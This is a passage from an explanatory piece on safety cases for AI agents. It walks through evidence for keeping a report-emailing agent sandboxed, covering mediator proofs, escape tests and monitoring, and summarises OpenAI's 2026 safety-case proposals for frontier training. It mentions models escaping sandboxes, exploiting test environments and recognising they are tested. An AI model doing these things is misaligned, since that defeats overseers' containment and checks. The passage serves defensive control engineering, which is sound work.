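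| Sub-claim | Evidence | Withdraw the case if |
|---|---|---|
| The policy forbids every outcome the owner wants to prevent | The owner's review of each rule; a search of short call sequences that finds the intended email and no forbidden outcome | A tool changes, or somebody finds a harmful sequence that the policy allows |
| The mediator and broker carry out only what the policy allows | A proof for the deployed version that fails when a developer deletes the line recording a send; random tests of the parser and broker | The code changes without a new proof and tests, or a bug in the verifier, parser or broker could change a decision |
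| The sandbox has no exit except the broker | A list of its devices, credentials and shared files; escape attempts by a capable model | An escape succeeds, a relevant flaw has no fix installed, or the owner switches to a stronger model |
| The script cannot change the mediator, its record or the original report | Separate machines and accounts; a copy of the report in the sandbox | The script gains write access to any of them |
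| The permitted email reveals only public fields | Tests of Sanitize; a fixed row order and sending time | The report's format changes, or a public field turns out to contain private data |

The owner needs all five sub-claims to hold, so the doubts about them add up. If each is 2% doubtful, the doubt about the main claim could reach 10%. An extra layer helps when it gives a second reason to believe one of the sub-claims. For example, a firewall outside the microVM would support the third sub-claim, because an upload would then have to get past both barriers. Their failure probabilities can be multiplied only to the extent that the two barriers fail independently.

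The mediator's proof remains valid for any model, but escape tests are evidence only about attackers no more capable than the model that made the attempts. The owner therefore has to repeat the tests for a stronger model, even if the sandbox is unchanged.

Littlewood and Rushby recommend that a monitor check properties taken directly from the safety case rather than a component's detailed requirements. On the A340, such a monitor would have checked how fuel was distributed among the tanks and could have raised an alarm much earlier in the flight. For the report task, the monitor should count the messages that leave the broker rather than the calls that the email tool accepts, because the mail library may retry on its own.

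The main claim covers only the agent's actions, so the safety case should state that the claim does not cover harm caused by a false statement in the agent's answer.

### OpenAI's proposals for safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes similar documentation for a much harder problem. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

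The guidelines cover training, not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains. Several of them would still improve the case for the report task:

- **Containment.** OpenAI recommends repeated attacks on the sandbox with versions of the model from the training run itself, after a safety analysis. It also recommends testing every service that the model could reach. The report's owner should likewise attack the broker as well as the microVM.
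- **Records.** OpenAI suggests write-once storage for transcripts of the agents' activity. The same storage would protect the mediator's log of refused calls.
- **Monitoring.** OpenAI wants live monitoring that alerts a person on call and automatically pauses a run before it causes harm. The report case has no such mechanism. The owner could add one that pauses the run when the agent tries to send the raw report to a stranger.

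The largest difference is that OpenAI relies first on training the model to behave well, partly by penalising attempts to exploit the test environment and by tracking whether the model recognises that it is being tested. The report case makes no claim about how the model will behave, and needs none because the agent has only a few permitted effects. A model in training may need a shell and a wide range of tools, so a mediator can prove much less about its actions. None of the measures The Indian Express lists is a formal proof.

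By November 2026, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its process, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Models and their safeguards now must pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before external release. OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. As the model gains wider access, alignment and system-level controls become more important. At each stage, OpenAI assesses whether the combined protections are enough for that model's capabilities and access.

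This approach doesn't treat the number of layers as a measure of safety, but its value depends on who checks the assessment. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review it, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. The report's owner also needs an independent check, on a smaller scale. If the person who wrote the policy also approves the safety case, one misunderstanding can affect both, so someone else should look for a sequence of actions that is consistent with all the evidence and still leaks the report.
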